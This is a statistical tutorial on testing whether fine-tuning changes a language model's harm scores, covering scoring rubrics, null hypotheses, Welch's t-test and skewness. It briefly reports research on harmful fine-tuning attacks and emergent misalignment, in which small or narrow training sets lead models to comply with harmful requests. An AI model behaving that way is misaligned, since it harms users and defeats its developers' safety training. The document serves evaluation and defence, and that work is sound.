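# Two-sample tests for changes in evaluation scores after fine-tuning

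## Harm scores before and after fine-tuning

A two-sample test assesses whether two sets of measurements differ by more than chance would produce. Here the measurements are harm scores, which measure how harmful a language model's answers are, with higher scores for worse answers. The baseline scores, X, come from the model before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The scores Y come from the same model after fine-tuning, so a positive difference Y − X means its answers were more harmful after fine-tuning.

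Fine-tuning a model for one task can change its behavior well beyond that task. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its safety, though less. Later research studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) surveys the commercial setting, in which a provider trains a model to be safe and then fine-tunes it on a customer's data, usually without a second round of safety training, so an evaluation is needed to detect any damage.

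### From an answer to a number

An evaluation starts from a fixed list of prompts. The model answers each prompt once or several times, and a judge reads the prompt and answer and assigns a score. The judge can be a person, a classifier trained for the job, or a general language model that follows a written rubric. If a prompt has several answers, the researcher averages their scores or keeps the worst one to get the per-prompt harm score. Judges make errors, and the scoring rules also affect the results. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

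The simplest score is a yes-or-no label. Huang and colleagues use a moderation model that marks each answer as harmful or not. If harmful answers score 1 and harmless answers score 0, the mean score is the share of harmful answers.

Ratings from 1 to 5 preserve some of the differences in how harmful answers are. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 rate every answer on this scale. They report both the mean rating and the share of answers rated 5, the top rating. These two measures can change by different amounts. If fine-tuning moved every answer from 1 to 3, the mean would rise by two points and the share of fives would stay at zero.

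Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a finer scale because many earlier judges counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success for the attacker, however empty it was. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts. A language model decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

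score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Every refusal scores exactly 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both counts. Only nine values are possible, in steps of 0.125, and a model that refuses most of the prompts has most of its scores on the lowest of them. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, the rubric's scores averaged 0.012 above the human ones, against 0.484 for a simple search for refusal phrases. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, use StrongREJECT as their main harm measure for fine-tuned models. Increases in it correlated with increases on three other safety benchmarks at 0.54 to 0.71, which is loose enough that two benchmarks could well disagree about a small change.

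Toxicity scores are probabilities, usually from Perspective API, an online service for rating text. *GLaM* (2021) describes the API's output as the probability that people would consider a text rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make them leave a conversation. The API does not accept empty text, so *GLaM* assigns 0.0 to an empty answer. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced two summaries over 25 continuations of each prompt: the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes this as the standard protocol, with a toxicity threshold of 0.5, and *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still reports measures under the same two names.

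Research on emergent misalignment mostly relies on a judge's ratings of alignment from 0 to 100, where higher is better. (Subtracting the rating from 100 gives a harm score.) The judge rates coherence separately, and an answer counts as misaligned when its alignment rating is below 30 and its coherence rating is high enough. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, apply the alignment threshold to eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and require a coherence rating above 50. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, require at least 70. They collected eight answers to each of 168 prompts from three fine-tuned versions of a small model, and found misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. Using a threshold discards much of the information in the ratings. If fine-tuning lowered every alignment rating from 95 to 35,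 the misalignment rate would stay at zero.

A before-and-after comparison needs a rule for refusals, because fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) drop refusals, code and incoherent answers before they compute the share of answers scoring below 30. Domingues and colleagues count refusals where refusing is the right response, and drop them where the judge needs an answer to compare with a reference. Suppose the baseline refuses 80 of 100 prompts and answers 2 of the other 20 harmfully, while the fine-tuned model refuses 20 and answers 8 of the other 80 harmfully. If refusals are dropped, both models have a harm rate of 10%, although the fine-tuned model gave four times as many harmful answers.

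### Statistical vocabulary

Take ten prompts, nine with a harm score of 0 and one with a score of 1. Four quantities describe such a set.

- The mean is the sum divided by the number of scores, here 0.1.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09. Its square root, 0.3, is the standard deviation (SD). When the ten scores serve as a sample from a larger population, the usual estimate divides by nine instead of ten and gives 0.1.
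- The skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation: 0.072 / 0.027, or about 2.7. It is positive because one score lies far above the rest.
- A quantile marks a position in the sorted scores. The 0.9 quantile is the smallest value with at least 90% of the scores at or below it, which here is 0. The 0.95 quantile is 1.

A second example can introduce the other terms a test needs. Suppose both models answer the same prompts and a judge labels each answer as harmful or not. The models' labels differ on six prompts, and on all six the fine-tuned model's answer is the harmful one.

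The null hypothesis is the assumption of no change that a test is designed to reject. Here, it means that wherever the labels differ, either model is equally likely to be the harmful one. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If the prompts are independent, the probability of six out of six is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 0.016. This p-value is one-sided because it counts only results in the direction of more harm. A two-sided test also counts six out of six in the opposite direction, which gives a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.031. A one-sided test suits a question fixed in advance, such as whether harm has increased, but it cannot detect a decrease.

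Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The Type I error rate is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. With six differing prompts, the one-sided test can reject only if the fine-tuned model is the harmful one on all six, because five or more has a probability of 7/64, or about 0.11, under the null. Its Type I error rate is therefore 1.6%, well below the nominal 5%. Power is how often a test rejects when a change of a given size is real. If the fine-tuned model has an 80% chance of being the harmful one on each differing prompt, the power is 0.8⁶, or 26%. The test would miss this fairly strong effect about three times in four, so a p-value above 0.05 from so few prompts is poor evidence that nothing changed.

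### Why the shape moves with the mean

Fine-tuning can raise harm scores on only some prompts, whereas textbook comparisons often treat a change as a shift, with every score moving up by the same amount. Suppose the baseline model refuses every prompt and always scores 0. After fine-tuning, it still refuses most prompts, but a share p of all prompts now score 1. The new scores are a mixture of zeros and ones, so p alone determines their distribution.

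If a score is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its mean is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the mean squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The mean cubed deviation from the mean is (1 − p)(−p)³ + p(1 − p)³, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Dividing by the cube of the standard deviation gives a skewness of (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)).

| Share p turned harmful | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Skewness |
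|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 9.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.218 | 4.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.2100 | 0.458 | 0.87 |

From the first row to the second, the mean increases fivefold, the variance increases almost fivefold, and the skewness falls by more than half. The median is 0 in every row, and the 0.9 quantile is 0 in the first two rows and 1 in the third. A change of this kind never changes only the mean. The scores are most skewed when harmful answers are rare, which is also when a small increase is hardest to detect.

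Real scores can fall between 0 and 1, which makes the link between the mean and the variance looser. The square of a score in this range is no larger than the score itself, so a mean of m limits the variance to at most m(1 − m), which is reached when every score is 0 or 1. The variance must therefore be small when the mean is near 0, but a higher mean allows a larger variance without requiring it. For example, if every score moved from 0 to 0.3, the variance would stay at 0.

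Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 and tested them on 320 prompts. They rescaled a judge's ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale and kept the worst of ten answers per prompt, so their means are higher than single answers would give. The baseline models had a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Models trained on insecure code had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.40, and those trained on wrong trivia answers had a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The largest possible standard deviations at those means are 0.26, 0.49 and 0.45, so the models reached between two thirds and about four fifths of the maximum. The standard deviation was largest for the mean closest to one half, where p(1 − p) peaks. Fine-tuning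 did not shift every score equally, since that would have left the standard deviation unchanged.

### Scores on individual questions

A benchmark average does not show which prompts' scores changed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared scores question by question. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and answers from a chemistry forum. Their three benchmarks are a set of 24 questions from the early research on emergent misalignment, the 320 harmfulness prompts of Vaugrante and colleagues, and 1,414 everyday user questions that they generated with three language models. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question, and a judge rated each answer from 0 (totally harmful) to 100 (totally harmless). Each question therefore has its own mean and standard deviation.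 This standard deviation measures how much the scores of repeated answers to one question vary, whereas the table above shows the spread across prompts.

They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the per-question values. It ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. They also computed Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. Each count below is the number of fine-tuned models with a Wilcoxon p-value under 0.01.

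| Benchmark | Models compared | Mean differs | SD differs | Average correlation, means | Average correlation, SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 early questions | 16 | 5 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 320 harmfulness prompts | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 1,414 user questions | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The correlation between mean scores before and after fine-tuning was about 0.3 on all three benchmarks. It was significant at the 0.01 level for none of the 16 models on the 24 questions, six of seven on the 320 prompts, and three of five on the 1,414 prompts. With only 24 questions, a correlation of this size is hard to distinguish from zero. The relation is also weak, because a straight-line fit on the earlier scores accounts for about 9% of the variation in the later ones (0.3 squared is 0.09).

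Zhang and colleagues wanted a baseline without safety training, so they compared each fine-tuned model with the pre-trained model, which has had no instruction training either. But they fine-tuned the later instruct version, and the choice of baseline can reverse the direction of the change. For one model trained on insecure code, they report scores for all three versions on the 24 questions. The fine-tuned model is more harmless than the pre-trained model on 13 questions and by 1.7 points on average, but less harmless than the instruct model on all 24, by 6.8 points on average. The standard deviations rise on 12 questions and fall on 12 relative to the pre-trained model, and rise on all 24 relative to the instruct model.

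Only the instruct comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning, and the mixture account fits it rather well. On one version of a question about making a quick buck, the mean rating fell from 99.96 to 73.73 while the standard deviation rose from 0.31 to 37.12. If every answer had scored either 0 or 100, the standard deviation at that mean would have been 44. So the fall probably comes much more from a minority of very harmful answers among many harmless ones than from a mild worsening of all the answers.

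## What it means for scores to have changed

A few very harmful answers can raise an average harm score by as much as a slight worsening of every answer. A tester checking whether fine-tuning changed the scores therefore has to decide which feature of the scores to test. Five features are commonly tested, each with its own null hypothesis that the feature stayed the same. Below, X is the baseline model's score on a randomly drawn prompt, and Y is the fine-tuned model's score on another prompt, drawn independently.

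- Equal means: E(Y) = E(X), where E is the average over all prompts.
- Equal distributions: P(Y ≤ t) = P(X ≤ t) for every value t, so every score is as common after fine-tuning as before.
- Relative effect of one half: P(Y > X) + ½ P(Y = X) = ½. The left-hand side is the relative effect, the probability that a random fine-tuned score exceeds a random baseline score, with ties counted as one half.
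- Equal spread: Var(Y) = Var(X).
- Equal upper tail: either P(Y > c) = P(X > c) for a threshold c fixed in advance, or equal TVaR. P(Y > c) is the exceedance rate. TVaR (tail value-at-risk, also called CVaR) is the mean score within a stated worst share of the prompts, such as the worst tenth.

The half-weight for ties matters for harm scores. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, which deals with continuous variables, writes the third null hypothesis as Prob(X < Y) = 0.5. Suppose a model refuses 80% of prompts and scores 0 on each refusal. If we randomly draw one score from each of two copies of this model, the scores tie at least 64% of the time, so Prob(X < Y) is at most 0.18 even though the models are identical. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* adds half the probability of a tie, which gives 0.5 for identical models.

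### The two-model example

One constructed pair of models makes it possible to compare the tests on the same data. The baseline scores 0 on half of all prompts and 0.1 on the other half. The fine-tuned model scores 0 on 95% of prompts and 1 on the remaining 5%. An evaluation draws 200 prompts for each model, with none in common. The population values are:

| Quantity | Baseline | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
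| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| Exceedance rate above 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A fine-tuned score of 1 occurs with probability 0.05 and exceeds every baseline score, so it contributes 0.05 to the relative effect. Both scores are 0 with probability 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and ties count half, which adds 0.2375. The relative effect is therefore 0.2875, well below one half.

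The fine-tuned model is equally harmful on average, less harmful in a typical comparison, and much more harmful in the tail. In a random pair, its score is lower with probability 0.475 and higher with probability 0.05. Each fall is 0.1, while the rises are 0.9 or 1 equally often, so they average 0.95. The falls lower the mean by 0.475 × 0.1 = 0.0475 and the rises raise it by 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the mean doesn't change.

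The same cancellation appears in the exceedance rates. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under the exceedance rate plotted against the threshold. The baseline's rate is 0.5 for thresholds below 0.1 and zero from 0.1 on, which gives an area of 0.05. The fine-tuned model's rate is 0.05 for thresholds up to 1, which gives the same area. Because the two curves cross, the direction of the change depends on the threshold. The share of harmful answers falls from 50% to 5% with a threshold of 0.05, but rises from zero to 5% with a threshold of 0.5.

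TVaR similarly depends on the chosen share, since both models average 0.1 over their worst half. It also depends on the exact definition. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) defines it as the mean of the scores above the 90th percentile. This gives 1 for the fine-tuned model, whose 90th percentile is 0. Averaging the worst tenth of its scores instead gives 0.5, since half are ones and half are zeros. The two definitions agree when scores are continuous, but they differ here because of the ties at 0.

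### Which null hypotheses imply which

Equal distributions imply the other four. The mean, the variance, the exceedance rate and TVaR depend only on the distribution, so they are equal if the distributions are. If X and Y are independent with the same distribution, P(Y > X) equals P(X > Y) by symmetry, so the relative effect is one half.

None of the other four implies equal distributions or any of the others. Exactly one of them is true in each row of the next table. Where a cell lists two scores without percentages, they are equally likely.

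| Baseline scores | Fine-tuned scores | Means | Relative effect | Variances | Exceedance rates above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.1 | 0 (95%) or 1 (5%) | **equal** | 0.2875 | 0.0025, 0.0475 | 0, 0.05 |
| always 0.1 | 0 or 1 | 0.1, 0.5 | **one half** | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| 0 or 0.1 | 0.8 or 0.9 | 0.05, 0.85 | 1 | **equal** | 0, 1 |
| always 0 | 0 or 0.4 | 0, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0, 0.04 | **equal** |

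Two score distributions can differ even when all four of these summaries show no change. For example, both models might score 1 on 5% of prompts. On the rest, the baseline scores 0.1 or 0.3 equally often, and the fine-tuned model scores 0, 0.2 or 0.4 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. The two models then have the same mean, variance and exceedance rate above 0.5, and the relative effect is one half.

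Most of these distinctions disappear for yes-or-no labels. If the share of harmful answers is p before fine-tuning and q after it, the difference in means is q − p, the relative effect is ½ + (q − p)/2, and the exceedance rates above 0.5 are p and q. Equal means, equal distributions, a relative effect of one half and equal exceedance rates are then the same hypothesis. Equality of variances is a slightly weaker hypothesis, because the variance p(1 − p) is the same for shares of 10% and 90%. The choice of null hypothesis therefore matters mainly for graded scores.

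### Same behavior, or more harm?

A tester may want to know whether the fine-tuned model still behaves like the baseline, or whether it is more harmful. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two settings for the first question. A developer keeps fine-tuning a deployed model and wants to detect any drastic change outside the intended task. A regulator who can only send prompts to a certified model wants to check that it still behaves as it did at certification. The paper's null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions of behavior scores is no larger than a tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the hypothesis is that the distributions are equal. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether distributions of the generated text itself are equal, for models that someone has compressed, watermarked, fine-tuned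 or replaced, and *You've Changed* (2025) does the same for psycholinguistic features of the text.

The argument for making equal distributions the primary target is that the tester doesn't have to guess in advance what form the damage will take. In the two-model example, the distributions clearly differ even though the means agree. The drawback is that such a test doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates much better. The average translation score was 0.168 for Llama 3 and 0.297 for Aya, and their test flagged the difference in nearly every run after only 100 samples. For harm scores, the test would also flag a fine-tuning run that made the model safer.

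Exact equality is also a strict standard. Richter and colleagues measured a small distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings, without any fine-tuning. However, equal score distributions do not guarantee equal behavior. Fine-tuning could make a model harmful on ten medical prompts and safe on ten prompts about weapons without changing the distribution of harm scores.

Judging whether a model has become more harmful requires a directed measure, one with a better and a worse end. The mean, the relative effect, the exceedance rate and TVaR all qualify. Spread does not, since a model can become less variable by being harmful every time. In practice, testing whether the scores changed and testing whether the model became more harmful may well give the same answer. When Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, average toxicity rose roughly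 in step with the distance from the original distribution. But the two-model example shows that this agreement can't be relied on, because there the direction of the change depends on the measure.

### Expected harm and the scale of the scores

The clearest argument for the mean comes from health economics, where costs are also skewed and often zero. Barber and Thompson (2000), in *Analysis of cost data in randomized trials*, argue that analysis must focus on arithmetic mean costs because these reflect the total cost of treating all patients. *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* says it is widely accepted that policy makers need the population mean, even though medical statisticians traditionally used rank methods for such data. The same reasoning applies to harm. If a score of 1 represents ten times as much harm as a score of 0.1, the mean score times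 the number of answers is proportional to the total harm, and severe answers count in proportion to the harm they represent.

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount. The StrongREJECT score described earlier nevertheless treats equal steps in a rating as equal steps in harm. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific misuse, multiplies ratings. Its score for an answer that is not a refusal is H × (E + N) / 8, where H is the severity of the request from 1 to 5, and E and N rate from 1 to 4 how executable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. An answer with the highest ratings to a request of severity 1 scores 1 × (4 + 4) / 8 = 1. An answer with the lowest ratings to a request of severity 4 also scores 4 × (1 + 1) / 8 = 1. Treating these two answers as equally harmful is a judgment about how much the severity of a request should offset lower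 ratings for the answer, and this judgment is left implicit in the formula.

The choice of scale can change the result of a comparison. If the true harm in the two-model example were the square of each score, the mean harm would be 0.005 for the baseline and 0.05 for the fine-tuned model, ten times as high. If the true harm were the square root of each score, the mean would be 0.158 for the baseline and still 0.05 for the fine-tuned model. Both transformations keep the scores in the same order, so the relative effect stays at 0.2875, and the exceedance rates do not change if the threshold is transformed with the scores. Comparisons of means, variances and TVaR depend on the spacing of the scale, whereas equality of distributions, the relative effect and the exceedance rate depend only on the order.

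Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that averaging ordinal ratings can produce false alarms, missed effects and even the wrong order of two means. Averaging several ratings together does not prevent these errors. They recommend models such as ordered probit, which treat each rating as a range on an unobserved continuous scale. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, raise the same objection for ratings by language-model judges and propose a model that allows for unequal steps between ratings and differences in severity between judges. These models address the spacing of the ratings, but their underlying scale isn't necessarily proportional to harm either.

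Another response is to use only ranks. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, chose a rank test partly because their judge rated harm from 1 to 5. But *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021), a post on the statistics blog notstatschat, argues that ranks do not avoid the judgment. When some scores improve and others worsen, any overall verdict must weigh many small changes against a few severe ones. A rank test does this without information about severity, and gives more weight per observation to common values than to rare ones. This is why the relative effect of 0.2875 in the two-model example favors the fine-tuned model.

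The relative effect can form a cycle, as the post points out for pairwise orderings of this kind. Suppose a model's answers all have a harm rating of 3. After one round of fine-tuning, 40% of its answers rate 1 and 60% rate 4, which gives a relative effect of 0.6. After a second round, 60% rate 2 and 40% rate 5, and the relative effect against the previous version is 0.64. A third round returns every answer to 3, with a relative effect of 0.6. Each round looks like an increase in harm, yet the model ends where it began. Comparing means can't produce such a cycle, because each model has a single mean, which can't rise in every round and still return to its starting value.

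If the fine-tuned model's exceedance rate is at least as high as the baseline's at every threshold, its mean is at least as high under every scale that keeps the scores in order. If the two models' exceedance curves cross, which mean is higher can depend on the scale, so the tester has to defend a weighting of the ratings, preferably one fixed before seeing the scores. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends that evaluations which aggregate judges' scores report the full distribution and the exceedance rates at a range of thresholds, which would let readers see whether the curves cross.

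### The case for the tail

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behavior will occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that such behavior is disproportionately harmful and invisible in average-case evaluation. The disproportionate harm is a reason to use a tail measure, because a score capped at 1 cannot give a catastrophic answer a hundred times the weight of a bad one. High query volume alone is not a reason, since it multiplies mild harm as well. An exceedance rate avoids the need to assign a weight to the worst answers, but it ignores everything below the threshold.

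Real models can come close to the two-model example. *SHARP* (2026) measured social harm on a logarithmic risk scale and found mean values of 0.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Over the worst 5% of prompts, the averages were 3.50 and 3.78, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a worse tail despite its slightly lower mean. The tail gap is modest, and these are two different models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, but comparing only the overall means would have missed the gap.

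### What a rejection supports

Rejecting equal means with a valid test also supports the claim that the distributions differ, because equal distributions have equal means. The same holds for the relative effect, the spread and the tail. No other inference from one of these changes to another is safe. A rejection of equal distributions doesn't show which feature changed, and a relative effect below one half doesn't show that mean harm fell. In the two-model example, the relative effect is 0.2875 even though the means are equal and both medians are 0 by the definition of a quantile given earlier.

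Fay and Proschan (2010) show in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?* that the same decision rule and p-value can belong to many sets of assumptions, each with its own interpretation, which explains part of the confusion. A test may control its Type I error rate under one null hypothesis but not under a wider one. For instance, *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) notes that the usual rank test estimates its variance correctly only if the two distributions are equal, so it is not generally a valid test of a relative effect of one half.

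*Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) shows how a permutation test can lead to a conclusion opposite to the truth. The test shuffles the scores between the models and is exact when the two distributions are equal. If a tester uses it to compare means, and both the variances and the sample sizes differ, it can reject far more often than 5% of the time even though the means are equal. If the fine-tuned model's mean is instead very slightly lower, the rejection rate barely changes, so the test will still often reject with an observed difference above zero. The tester will then report that harm has increased when the true mean has fallen.

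A failure to reject is even weaker evidence, and not only because the test may have low power. In the two-model example, the means are the same, so comparing them cannot detect the new 5% of maximally harmful answers, however many prompts the tester adds.

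## Welch's t-test and what skewness does to it

The usual way to compare mean harm scores is a t-test, which divides the difference between the two sample means by an estimate of that difference's standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation the difference would have over many repetitions of the evaluation. Student's and Welch's tests estimate it differently. In the formulas below, nX and nY are the numbers of baseline and fine-tuned scores, X̄ and Ȳ are their sample means, and sX² and sY² are their sample variances, with denominators nX − 1 and nY − 1.

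Student's test assumes that both models' scores have the same variance, so it pools the two samples into one estimate:

s² = ((nX − 1)sX² + (nY − 1)sY²) / (nX + nY − 2)

t = (Ȳ − X̄) / √(s²/nX + s²/nY)

If the scores are normal with equal means and equal variances, t follows a t distribution with nX + nY − 2 degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the standard normal but has heavier tails, and the difference shrinks as the degrees of freedom increase. With several hundred scores, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when |t| exceeds about 1.96.

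### Why pooling fails

Suppose a tester has 1,000 baseline scores and collects only 100 from the fine-tuned model. The scores follow the two-model example, so the means are equal and the variances are 0.0025 for the baseline and 0.0475 for the fine-tuned model. The true variance of the difference in means is 0.0025/1000 + 0.0475/100 = 0.0004775, which gives a standard error of 0.0219. The pooled variance is about 0.0066, because the larger sample gets more weight and has the smaller variance. Student's test therefore uses a standard error of about 0.0085.

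The test rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 × 0.0085, or about 0.0166, which is only 0.76 true standard errors. A normal variable is at least that far from its mean about 45% of the time, so the nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis at about that rate. Adding up the probabilities of the possible samples, instead of using the normal approximation, gives about 47%.

Swapping the sample sizes has the opposite effect. With 100 baseline and 1,000 fine-tuned scores, the pooled standard error is typically more than two and a half times as large as it should be, and the test would wrongly reject in about 3 of every 100,000 evaluations. It would also miss most real changes. With equal sample sizes, the pooled formula gives the correct standard error even if the variances differ.

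Welch's test estimates the two variances separately. Let a = sX²/nX and b = sY²/nY. The statistic and the Welch–Satterthwaite degrees of freedom are

t = (Ȳ − X̄) / √(a + b)

degrees of freedom = (a + b)² / (a²/(nX − 1) + b²/(nY − 1)).

With 1,000 scores from the original model and 100 from the fine-tuned one, Welch's formula gives about 100 degrees of freedom if it uses the population variances. This is close to the 99 that the fine-tuned sample would have alone, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from that sample. With 200 scores per model, the formula gives about 220. In practice it uses sample variances, so the degrees of freedom vary from one evaluation to the next, as Derrick, Toher and White (2016) show by simulation in *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust*.

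Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend Welch's test as the default because it controls the Type I error rate better than Student's t-test when variances differ and loses little when they are equal. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) calls it the industry standard for comparing two groups in online experiments. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) report Welch statistics for fine-tuned medical language models in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*.

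But Welch's test only removes the assumption of equal variances. In the data supplement to *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, de Winter (2025) confirms that the test's false positive rate stays close to the nominal level for normal data, but finds too many false positives when the distributions are skewed and the sample sizes are unequal. *Analyzing lognormal data* warns researchers against switching to Welch's test to deal with skewed data. In its worked example, Student's and Welch's tests both give a p-value of 0.22, even though the two groups have very different standard deviations.

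In the example with 1,000 and 100 scores, Welch's test rejects about 11% of the time, which is far better than 47% but still more than twice the nominal rate. Nearly all of these false rejections are in the direction of less harm.

### Low means come with small standard errors

Skewness affects Welch's t because it makes the numerator and denominator correlated. In right-skewed data, a sample that happens to contain few of the rare high scores has both a low mean and a low variance. The difference in means is then negative and the estimated standard error is too small, which makes t even more negative. A sample with many high scores has a high mean and a high variance, so the larger standard error brings t closer to zero.

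With 200 scores per model in the two-model example, the fine-tuned sample contains 10 ones on average. We assume that the baseline sample has exactly its population mean, 0.05, and its population variance. If the fine-tuned sample has 5 ones, its mean is 0.025 and t is −2.15, which is significant. If it has 15 ones, its mean is 0.075, just as far from the baseline's, but t is only 1.32 because the fine-tuned sample's variance is nearly three times as large as with 5 ones.

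In this example, right-skewed scores cause more false findings of decreased harm than of increased harm, because the standard error is estimated from the same scores. If the tester knew the true standard error, the imbalance would be smaller and in the opposite direction, because the sample mean is itself slightly right-skewed. About 3.2% of evaluations would then have a statistic above 1.96, and about 1.8% would have one below −1.96.

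### The error in each tail

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, calculate the size of the effect for online experiments, where a few very active users produce much of the activity. They start from the skewness of the difference in sample means. If m3 is the third central moment, the average cubed distance from the mean, this skewness is

(m3Y/nY² − m3X/nX²) / (varX/nX + varY/nY)^1.5.

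With n scores per model, it simplifies to

(m3Y − m3X) / (√n (varX + varY)^1.5).

They then use an Edgeworth expansion, which corrects the normal approximation for skewness and higher moments. To first order, a positive skewness adds the following amount to the probability of a false rejection in the lower tail and subtracts it from the probability in the upper tail:

tail error = (skewness/6) φ(z)(2z² + 1).

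Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off z. For a two-sided 5% test, z is 1.96, φ(z) is 0.0584 and 2z² + 1 is 8.68, so the tail error is about 0.085 times the skewness.

In the two-model example, the baseline scores are symmetric about 0.05, so m3X is 0. The formula for yes-or-no scores given earlier makes m3Y equal to 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.04275. With 200 scores per model, the skewness is 0.04275 / (√200 × 0.05^1.5), or about 0.27, and the tail error is 0.023. Each tail should contain 2.5% of evaluations if the means are equal, but the results are quite different:

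| Calculation | Rejects towards less harm | Rejects towards more harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| First-order formula | 4.8% | 0.2% | 5% |
| With the second-order term | 5.7% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Direct calculation | 5.8% | 0.9% | 6.7% |

The direct calculation adds up the probabilities of the possible numbers of ones in the fine-tuned sample and of 0.1s in the baseline sample. The second-order term comes from the same paper and also uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Including it brings the result close to the direct one. The proof doesn't strictly cover this case because it requires Cramér's condition, a smoothness condition that no score with a finite number of possible values satisfies. For ratings and yes-or-no labels, the formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the error, and a simulation is a sensible check.

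The formula also becomes less reliable at stricter significance levels. Zholud (2014), in *Tail approximations for the Student t-, F-, and Welch statistics*, notes that Edgeworth expansions improve on the normal approximation but are still inaccurate in the tails. In the two-model example, the first-order formula gives a negative upper-tail probability for a two-sided test at the 0.1% level. Testers who use a strict level because they are comparing many models therefore can't rely on the formula.

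### Slow to detect added harm

For a safety evaluation, the direction of an error matters more than the total error rate. In the two-model example, a false finding that the model became safer is about six times as likely as a false finding that it became more harmful. The test also detects a real increase in harm less often than the normal approximation predicts. If 8% of the fine-tuned scores were ones, mean harm would have risen from 0.05 to 0.08. The approximation predicts that the test would detect this rise in 34% of evaluations, but direct calculation gives 28%.

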